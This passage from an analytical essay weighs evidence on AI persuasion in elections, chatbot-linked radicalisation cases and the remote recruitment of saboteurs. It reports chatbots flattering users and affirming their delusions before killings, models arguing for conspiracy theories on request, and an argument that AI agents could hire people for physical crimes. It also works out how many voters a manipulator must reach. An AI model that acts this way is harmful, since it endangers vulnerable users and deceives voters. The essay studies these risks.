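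In 2024, many countries held elections without visible disruption by AI. Researchers who examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on those elections, but not subtle ones.

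They add that a mass shift in votes would have left traces, such as a gap between polls and results. A ten-point swing would, but a one-point swing could go unnoticed because polls often miss by more than a point for ordinary reasons. Their essay is also explicitly about democracies, where the press and rival parties can expose a manipulator.

Past false alarms are a reason to start out sceptical, but they don't rule out large average effects or extreme cases. The record of false alarms is also selective, because people don't usually call an alarm a panic if it proves justified. Radio aroused similar fears, and broadcasters did little harm in most countries but a great deal in Rwanda.

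AI's limited effect on the 2024 elections may not last. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI did not cause the widespread damage that some people had feared, but warn against assuming that this will continue. Simon and Altay cite a review of the American campaign by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most teams used AI to draft emails and social media posts and to organise events. Only a handful tried more ambitious uses, such as engaging with voters in real time. The 2024 elections were therefore a far better test of cheap AI-generated content than of persuasive conversation, which has the largest effects in the laboratory.

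## Swinging an election

Even if AI could change the result of an election, the changed result might not be a catastrophe. Researchers can measure much of what affects whether AI could change a result, such as how far chatbots move opinions and how many voters use them. But whether the change would be a catastrophe depends on what the country would have done under the other winner, which nobody can observe.

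### How many voters a system must reach

Suppose ten million people vote and one candidate leads by 100,000. An AI system argues for her opponent in conversations with 5% of voters, or 500,000 people, and raises support for him among them by three percentage points. A third of that effect lasts until polling day, so 1% of these people, or 5,000, switch their votes. Each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to him, so her lead shrinks by 10,000. If the system reaches half of all voters, 50,000 switch and the lead disappears.

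The share of voters a system must reach is therefore the margin divided by twice the lasting effect, both in percentage points. If the margin and the lasting effect are each one point, the system must reach 50% of voters. With the same effect and a margin of a tenth of a point, 5% would be enough.

| Reached for the trailing candidate | Reached for the leader | Lasting effect, in points | Net votes switched | Lead that remains |
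|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1 | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| 8% | None | 1 | 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 50% | None | 1 | 50,000 | None |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 40% | 1 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| 50% | None | 0.125 | 6,250 | 87,500 |

If both candidates use equally good AI systems and reach equally many people, the leader keeps her whole lead. If her opponent reaches 50% of people and she reaches 40%, he benefits only from the 10-point difference, so the race would have to be much closer for him to win than if he alone used AI.

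The three-point effect is similar to what chatbots achieved with likely Trump voters in the 2024 American experiment, but that experiment measured volunteers' attitudes. The last row uses Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact, which is that it changes one vote in 800. At that rate, a system that reached half the country would still leave the leader comfortably ahead.

Reach is the harder condition to meet. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That figure covers all chatbots combined, and most people who ask them about politics want facts, such as the date of the vote, more than advice on whom to choose. AI summaries in search results reach more people. In a survey of voters reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters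 ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), about two in five had already received election details from these summaries, though a short summary probably persuades less than a conversation.

A manipulator could benefit from holding the conversations the night before the vote. The full three points would then count, and reaching 17% of voters would erase the lead.

### What a changed mind costs

An outside campaign has to pay for its audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for a policy on college fees by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. They estimated that, outside the experiments, each lasting change of mind would cost $48–$74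 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements.

The comparison depends on an assumption that favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive if people were free to ignore it. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest for the video but let the chatbot keep its full effect, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well chatbots work. With the median estimate, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded. Applying the same discount to the chatbot would raise its cost to roughly $340–$530. That discount may be too large, since people who choose to chat are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to end. Still, the study gives little reason to think that chatbots are cheaper. The estimates also count a changed opinion on a policy as a "vote", although changing someone's opinion on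 a policy is easier than getting them to vote for a different party.

The researchers also found that few people would talk to a political chatbot. They showed 8,253 people a Meta ad offering $1 for a conversation, and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to all ten million voters in the example would produce about 88,000 conversations. Even with the full five-point effect, about 4,400 people would switch, fewer than in the 5% case.

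Models have since become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models with 19,145 participants. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for the same college policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They measured this right after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of the gap lasts. An advantage of that size would cut the cost per person by about a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the discount.

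These costs are much lower for a company that runs a popular assistant, because it doesn't need advertising to reach its users. It pays only for computing, which Chen and colleagues put at about five cents a conversation. If each conversation has a five-point effect, as they assume, that is $1 per changed mind.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the country's 2024 presidential election partly because of AI. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.94%, more than two million votes. The court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, with the runoff due that weekend.

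The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the Constitutional Court's reasons. The Constitutional Court relied on the declassified notes. It held that platform algorithms had promoted one candidate aggressively, that his material lacked the labels electoral law requires, and that his declared spending of zero could not be true. It also found that his non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" had disadvantaged the other candidates. The summary does not describe what the AI did or estimate how many votes any of this changed.

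Prosecutors have since added allegations. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, told reporters that Russia had run a campaign for Georgescu and that much of the social media promotion was AI-generated, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reports that prosecutors accuse a man of helping to finance a network of more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that posted over 2.1 million comments in support of Georgescu. A simple script could have posted that many, about 100 per account, without a language model. Russia's role is also disputed. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified documents contained no concrete evidence of it.

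No one appears to have published a credible estimate of how many votes the campaign moved, with or without AI. The gap between Georgescu's polling and his result was about 18 points across the whole electorate, far more than the laboratory effects could explain, however many voters the campaign plausibly reached. The polls may have missed some of his supporters. TikTok may also have had a large effect simply by introducing an unknown candidate to millions of people in a crowded race, where voters had no party label to judge him by. Persuasion could much more easily have decided who finished second, because the second- and third-place candidates were fewer than 3,000 votes apart.

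The missing estimate is also a legal problem. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that a court should annul an election only if irregularities may have affected the outcome. The court need not have proof that they did, but if it acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, it has to explain why it is convinced. The commission accepted that no one can easily count the votes changed by unfair campaigning, and it did not judge the Romanian facts. The European Court of Human Rights did not judge them either. It rejected Georgescu's complaint mainly because the right he invoked covers elections to a legislature.

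Romania therefore shows that suspected manipulation can lead a country to annul an election, but not that AI can win one. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and George Simion, another far-right candidate, lost it. Covert campaigning had continued. DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) describes fake and apparently hijacked accounts spreading pro-Russian messages on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

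### What audits of elections have found

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* helps explain why AI did so little damage in the 2024 elections. Half of the cases it examined were not deceptive, and the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. The best-known American case was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact, a magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, and nobody repeated it. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have helped deter others.

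The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), a republished NPR story. The Democrats won control of Congress, and two of their candidates whom the advertisements mocked most memorably won their Senate races: Abdul El-Sayed, shown laughing at a card that celebrated the 11 September attacks, and James Talarico, shown defacing a Bible.

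So one side used AI far more than the other and still lost, but this was not an experiment. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and the advertisements could have gained Republicans a point in every race without winning them the election. In the NPR story, the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggested that the advertisements may have failed partly because they were often absurd, but he was explaining the result after the fact. The result also matched many polls, so there is no sign of a large hidden swing.

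Foreign governments did little better. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X attracted attention mostly from within their own circles. An Iranian operation got further by using news outlets that already had readers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets. Some outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the effort. This is a cheap way to reach readers, although nobody has shown that the stories changed any votes.

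The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation is still not disrupting elections and that voters are quite discerning. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Voters who reject an absurd cartoon may still believe a plausible answer from a source they trust. Most of these audits also count only public material that someone noticed.

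Researchers have also begun to audit chatbots' answers. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had generated. Bode and Groome report that in a separate audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92–95% of the time, but less often in Spanish.

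At those error rates, if 8% of the ten million voters in the example each asked one such question, 40,000 to 64,000 of them would get a wrong answer. If one in ten of those people failed to vote as a result (an invented share), 4,000 to 6,400 votes would be lost, although the losses would mostly cancel out between the parties. An operator who gave wrong answers only to one side's supporters would make all the losses fall on that side, and would not need to change anyone's political views.

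Campaigns are also trying to influence the assistants from outside. Xinhua reports that the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a tool that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. The right-wing Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. If these efforts work, a campaign could reach an assistant's users without running the assistant, and users would have no obvious way to tell.

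### From a changed result to a catastrophe

A small influence on an election can have very large consequences, because the winner may control an army, a police force and in some countries nuclear weapons. Some elected leaders have used their office to make sure they never lost again. Manipulation that puts such a person in power could lead to a war or a lasting dictatorship.

The American election of 2000 is a useful test of this argument, though it had nothing to do with AI. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Political scientists estimated that a confusing ballot paper in Palm Beach County had led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for someone else by mistake. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the war and its aftermath. Gore had criticised the plans for war. If he would have kept the country out of the war,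 the ballot paper helped to cause a catastrophe.

Few people would call ballot design a catastrophic risk, and the reasons are also the main objections to the argument about AI. First, the attacks of 11 September 2001, a vote in Congress and the decisions of allied governments all came between the election and the invasion. Many people had the chance to stop the war and did not, so they bear more of the responsibility than whoever designed the ballot. Second, when the margin is 537 votes, almost anything could have changed the result, including the weather, a third candidate or a broken-down bus. Small influences always decide close elections, and AI would add one more.

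The point about small influences is weaker when someone controls the influence. The effects of rain roughly even out over many elections because rain isn't aimed at helping a particular candidate. An operator that could reliably move the margin by one point would get its preferred winner in every race closer than that, for as long as it went undetected, and could do so in several countries at once. It would in effect be governing without being elected, whatever any single winner did.

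Even so, changing the winner does not necessarily make things worse. An influence that flipped elections at random would prevent about as many wars as it caused. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on manipulators favouring dangerous candidates. This is plausible, because a candidate who intends to abolish elections has more to gain from winning one unfairly and less to fear from being caught later. Romanian prosecutors have sent Georgescu to trial for complicity in an attempted coup. If they are right, the covert campaign helped a dangerous candidate, but one unproven case is weak evidence that manipulators generally do so.

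Later choices protect a country more when more people have to go along with the winner. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Hitler became chancellor because conservative politicians persuaded the president to appoint him, and he gained dictatorial powers because parliament voted to grant them. Romania's president cannot make laws, and needs the prime minister's signature on decrees about treaties, mobilisation or a state of emergency. A manipulated win there would probably have done less damage than one in a country whose president can order a nuclear strike alone.

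The severity depends mostly on the worst and least likely outcomes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that AI has a one in 50 chance of deciding a particular election, and that the wrong winner is one percentage point more likely to start a war that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths. If the added chance is instead one in 10,000, but of a nuclear war that kills 100 million, the expected toll is 200. There is least evidence about the worst outcomes, so it is hard to justify a confident answer in either direction, and easy to get almost any total by changing the assumptions.

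Countries can sometimes correct a bad result before it does much harm. Austria reran a presidential runoff in 2016 after its constitutional court found irregularities, and the same candidate won. Ukraine reran its 2004 runoff after widespread fraud, and the result changed. Cancelling a result can itself be seen as undemocratic. In Romania, Elena Lasconi, who had been due to face Georgescu in the runoff, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". Courts may also have to act quickly, because some countries do not allow them to cancel a result once the winner has taken office. The Romanian court was able to act 12 days after the vote partly because the campaign had taken place in public on TikTok. If an AI assistant had promoted Georgescu in millions of private conversations instead, investigators might not have found evidence until he had taken office and appointed the judges who would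 hear the case.

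## Radicalising people to violence

A manipulator has to change many people's views slightly to swing an election, but could cause an attack by radicalising just one person or a small group to violence. The experiments on opinion are a poor guide to that kind of change, because most people who come to approve of violence never commit any.

### Radical opinions and radical actions

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) argue in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that "radicalisation" covers two different changes, one in what people think and one in what they do. They picture each as a pyramid, with most people at the bottom.

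| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to take up violence | Breaks the law and attacks civilians |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but not in violence | Takes part in legal politics |
| Base | Does not care | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one may be low in the other. In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes justified. About 50,000 adults in each country held this view, while perhaps a few hundred had taken part in jihadist violence. The two psychologists conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. A similar gap exists outside politics. In one survey of college students, 91% reported having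 had homicidal thoughts.

People without radical ideas also join in violence, out of revenge, boredom, a wish for status or love for a friend who has already joined. Most of the Rwandan killers Straus interviewed said someone had recruited them in person. Means and opportunity matter too. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had praised jihad online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

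So nobody can convert a 10-point shift in opinion into a number of attackers, but the number could still be large. If AI convinced 100,000 more people that violence was justified and 1% of them acted, there would be 1,000 new attackers. That estimate is probably much too high, because the 1% figure describes people whose views grew out of years of grievance and friendship, which someone persuaded in a ten-minute chat doesn't have. But a rate a hundred times lower would still produce ten attackers.

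The weak link between opinion and action is only partly reassuring, because AI can affect what people do without first changing what they think. In the petition experiments, it got more people to sign while barely changing their support for the causes. It is doubtful that AI could do the same for violence. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) surveyed American and Ukrainian students and a representative panel of Americans, and found that readiness for legal protest and readiness for illegal or violent action were correlated but distinct. They found only mixed support for the idea that activism leads people towards violence.

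*Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) adds that people's beliefs about public opinion can encourage or discourage political violence. A swarm of AI personas posing as neighbours who all approve of an attack could influence those beliefs.

Lone attackers are the hardest to explain with the model, because no group draws them in and their opinions may lead directly to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko divide them into two types. Some are well connected and have unusual sympathy for the victims of an injustice. Others have a grievance, few friends, little to lose and often depression. People of the second type may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot.

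### Changing conspiracy beliefs in both directions

Researchers cannot try to make volunteers violent, but they can study belief in conspiracy theories, some of which have led to violence. In 2020, false claims that 5G masts spread the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model argued against the theory using evidence suited to each person's reasons for believing it, while a control group talked to it about something else. People often hold such beliefs for years, but the conversations cut belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell as well.

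The paper later needed a correction. Phelan reported for the journal's publisher that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which reduce the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 and leave the 20% figure unchanged.

The method also works on beliefs closer to violence than UFOs. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief among 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory, and that those who had disliked Jews came to view them more favourably. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the method on fresh rumours after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald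 Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas reports that it also worked in these tests, among 1,514 Americans who already suspected a plot. The timing matters because inciters do well after an assassination, as RTLM did in Rwanda.

An operator could use the same kind of conversation to spread a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

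| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Standard safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o. A fifth company-supplied model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this use, but someone who wants to mislead people would choose a different model.

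Some of the other results are more reassuring. Large changes in belief are the ones that matter for violence, and in the first experiment 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, though a real manipulator would not provide that correction.

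Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also had some participants draft a social media post about their theory and state how likely they would be to share it. The share willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than nine percentage points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and neither rise was statistically significant. That share fell by about 24 points after the models argued against the theory. People seem to hesitate to publicly endorse something they have only just come to believe. If so, they should hesitate much more to carry out an attack. However, the posts were hypothetical, the participants had started out undecided, and the study did not cover committed believers.

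### What chatbots contributed to known cases

In the best-documented case, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had a loaded crossbow and told them he was there to kill the Queen. *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (Melley, 2023) reported his nine-year sentence, and its headline became the usual summary of the case. The judge's findings, in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), are more complicated than the headline.

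Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre by British troops. Hilliard was sure that Chail was not psychotic at that point. Chail ordered the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join Replika, an app for creating AI companions, until 2 December, when he began talking to one he called Sarai. The chatbot therefore cannot have given him the idea or led him to buy the crossbow.

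Over the next three weeks, the chatbot reassured him. He told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad, it said it did not think so, and when he asked about acting sooner, it told him that would be all right. By then he had become psychotic and believed that Sarai was a kind of angel whom he would join after death. He later described this as quite a big motive. A psychiatrist who treated him thought that his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist did not think he was psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions.

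Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail said he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that account. So the chatbot seems to have strengthened his resolve and then helped to end the attempt, though its makers intended neither.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbot had repeatedly agreed with his delusions, including his suspicion that his mother was plotting against him. This case is stronger evidence than Chail's that a chatbot reinforced the belief behind a killing. But Soelberg had a long history of mental illness, and nobody can know what he would have done without ChatGPT.

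Most of the other cases rest on allegations in lawsuits. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) describes a complaint about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. The family of one of those killed claims that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, which "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions and helped him plan the shooting. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find online and had not encouraged him. Ikner pleaded not guilty. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to kill him.

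In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account internally but had not told the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over when a company should break a user's confidence. The accusations there mostly concern practical help and the failure to warn anyone, which are serious but are not persuasion. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many separate events there were.

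Nobody keeps a matching list of people whom a chatbot talked out of violence. Chail is on record only because he was arrested.

### Why OpenAI's figures do not show causation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users that month, which would make these groups about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company gave no estimate for users planning to hurt someone else.

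These figures count ChatGPT users in distress, and there would be such users even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have it, several times the number OpenAI detected. But many of them would be well in any given week or would never mention their symptoms, so the comparison does not rule out harm from ChatGPT.

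Detection errors matter a great deal when cases are so rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false positives would be about 0.05% of all users and could account for most of the 0.07% flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, that the categories overlap, and that later measurements may not be comparable. The clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

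To find out whether ChatGPT causes such crises, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who received different treatment. An update that autumn may have made this possible. OpenAI estimates that it cut unsuitable replies in conversations about psychosis and similar problems by 65%. If those replies had been causing many of the crises, fewer users should have shown signs of crisis in the following months, provided OpenAI kept detecting those signs in the same way.

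### Many separate attacks

Suppose AI assistants have 1.2 billion users, and in a year they move one user in ten million to carry out an attack that he otherwise would not have. That would mean 120 attacks. If each killed two people, 240 people would die, yet no single attack would come near the 50-death threshold in California's law.

| Share of users moved to attack in a year | Attacks | Deaths |
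|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 12 | 24 |
| One in 10 million | 120 | 240 |
| One in a million | 1,200 | 2,400 |

All these rates are invented, but the known cases suggest that the true rate is low. Even if ChatGPT had caused the killings in Florida, Connecticut and Tumbler Ridge outright, that would be three attacks in about two years among about 800 million users, or roughly one user in 500 million a year. The true rate could be several times higher, because the police do not always read an attacker's chats and families do not always sue, but it would have to be 50 times higher to match the rate in the middle row.

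An increase of this size would also be hard to notice. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, and an extra 240 would be indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year variation. To detect them, someone would have to look for chatbot involvement in the records of individual cases.

People who think the harm is bounded can fairly point out that the weapon limits how many people die in each attack. One person with a gun or a knife rarely kills more than a few dozen people, however thoroughly a chatbot has convinced him. An AI system that also helped him get a far deadlier weapon would raise that limit, but safety frameworks already cover that risk separately. On this view, chatbot-inspired attacks are more like the harm from a dangerous consumer product than a catastrophe, and 240 deaths a year is a reason for recalls, lawsuits and regulation.

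### One system moving many people at once

That reasoning assumes the attacks are independent. Suppose instead that in 99 years out of 100 nobody attacks anyone, and that in the other year a single system leads 12,000 users to commit one attack each. The average is still 120 attacks a year, but 24,000 people die in that one year.

Users of a popular assistant share a common influence. In April 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. But a flattering model agrees with whatever each person already believes. Chail had a grievance against the Queen and Soelberg had one against his mother, so agreeing with both pushed them towards different targets. Such a flaw could cause many injuries in the same week without producing a joint attack.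 For a joint attack, someone would have to choose a target and steer users towards it.

The nearest human precedents are religious leaders with devoted followers. On 18 November 1978, more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, about a third of them children, died at Jonestown, its settlement in Guyana, after their leader, Jim Jones, told them to take poison. His influence led to a death toll many times the 50-death bar in one afternoon, with no army or state behind him.

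Persuasion was only part of what caused the deaths at Jonestown. Jones had moved his followers to a place they could not easily leave, held their passports, rehearsed the deaths with them beforehand and posted armed guards around them. Adults gave the poison to the children, and it is still disputed how many of the adults drank it willingly. Dozens of members were in the capital, Georgetown, when the order to die reached them by radio. One woman there killed her two younger children and then died along with her adult daughter, but most of the others did not obey. A chatbot is more like the radio order than like Jones, because it can urge people to act but has no physical control over them.

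The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows that a leader can cause mass casualties with far fewer people. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, attracted thousands of followers, including scientists and a heart surgeon. A small inner circle made nerve gas and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Most members knew nothing about the attack. Asahara's ability to persuade brought him the chemists, but the number of victims depended on the weapon and the organisation that made it.

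Both leaders needed years of personal contact, and neither could give much time to each follower. An AI system could give every user as much time as they wanted. If an assistant with 100 million users inspired that kind of devotion in one in 100,000 (another invented rate), it would have 1,000 followers, about as many as Jones had in Guyana. But they would be spread across the world, living among relatives, colleagues and doctors who might notice a change, and the assistant could not stop them from leaving.

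It would also have to keep all 1,000 followers quiet. If each had even a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 23,000. The operator could reduce the risk by never telling followers about each other, so that each warning exposed only one of them. But an AI company that received a warning could search its other accounts for the same pattern. Nobody could do that if the followers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

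A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. Deborah Layton escaped from Jonestown in May 1978. The following month, five months before the deaths there, she swore in a statement that Jones was rehearsing a mass suicide.

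## Recruiting people to act for an attacker or an AI system

An attacker does not have to radicalise people if they will do the job for money or do not know what the job is. He may need recruits because he is in another country or wants someone else to risk arrest. An AI system needs them because it can send messages, move money and write software, but cannot carry a parcel or stand outside a building. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can already commit physical crimes by hiring people through ordinary freelance websites.

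### Four ways to get a recruit

An attacker can recruit people by hiring, deceiving, converting or coercing them. He might use any of these methods to get a courier to leave a parcel bomb at a railway depot.

| Way | What he tells the courier | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The parcel is a bomb, and the job pays €3,000 | No |
| Deceiving | The parcel contains spare parts | Yes |
| Converting | The depot supplies an unjust war, and he has a duty to stop it | Only if the appeal deceives him or exploits a weakness |
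| Coercing | The police will get a video of his last crime unless he goes | No, it is a threat |

Real cases often combine these methods. On 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. British investigators concluded that the three did not know they were working for Russia, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). They knew they were committing arson and were deceived only about who the client was.

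Recruiters can also coerce the people they hire. UA.NEWS's *Russia is recruiting Ukrainian refugees to carry out sabotage operations* reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, Russian handlers make recruits film their work and can later use the footage to blackmail them. Ukraine has an interest in discouraging people from accepting such offers, but the method would be easy to use because recruiters ask for video as proof anyway.

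### Saboteurs recruited through messaging apps

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is the best-documented case of remote recruitment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to recruiting people online. The risk firm Dragonfly estimates that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*).

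The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC have studied the recruits in the most detail. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and only 26 people (15%) clearly supported the Kremlin. Eleven were under 18, and 44 had criminal records. Recruiters often started people on small, badly paid tasks, then raised the pay and the seriousness of the work.

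Some recruits believed a lie about the target. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. This is manipulation in the full sense, and it relied on the group's existing hatred. But the researchers could count only people who had been identified, so couriers who never learned what they were carrying are probably missing from the data.

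Other counts differ because investigators often cannot prove who ordered an attack. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* cites a narrower count of arson and serious sabotage, which rose from two incidents in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous three decades, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026).

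Recruiters make far more offers than people accept. Reporters from the outlet Vot Tak posed as job seekers on Telegram, and recruiters offered them $1,500 to burn a NATO vehicle in Lithuania and $3,000 for attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Vot Tak says that job chats had carried more than 20 million such disguised advertisements since the start of 2026, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), described in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, implies roughly 90 acts of sabotage in the year to September 2026. Even if every one began with an advertisement, that would be more than 200,000 advertisements per act. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, an Estonian security expert called the method "trash fishing" because it rarely works but costs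 almost nothing.

### AI agents that hire people

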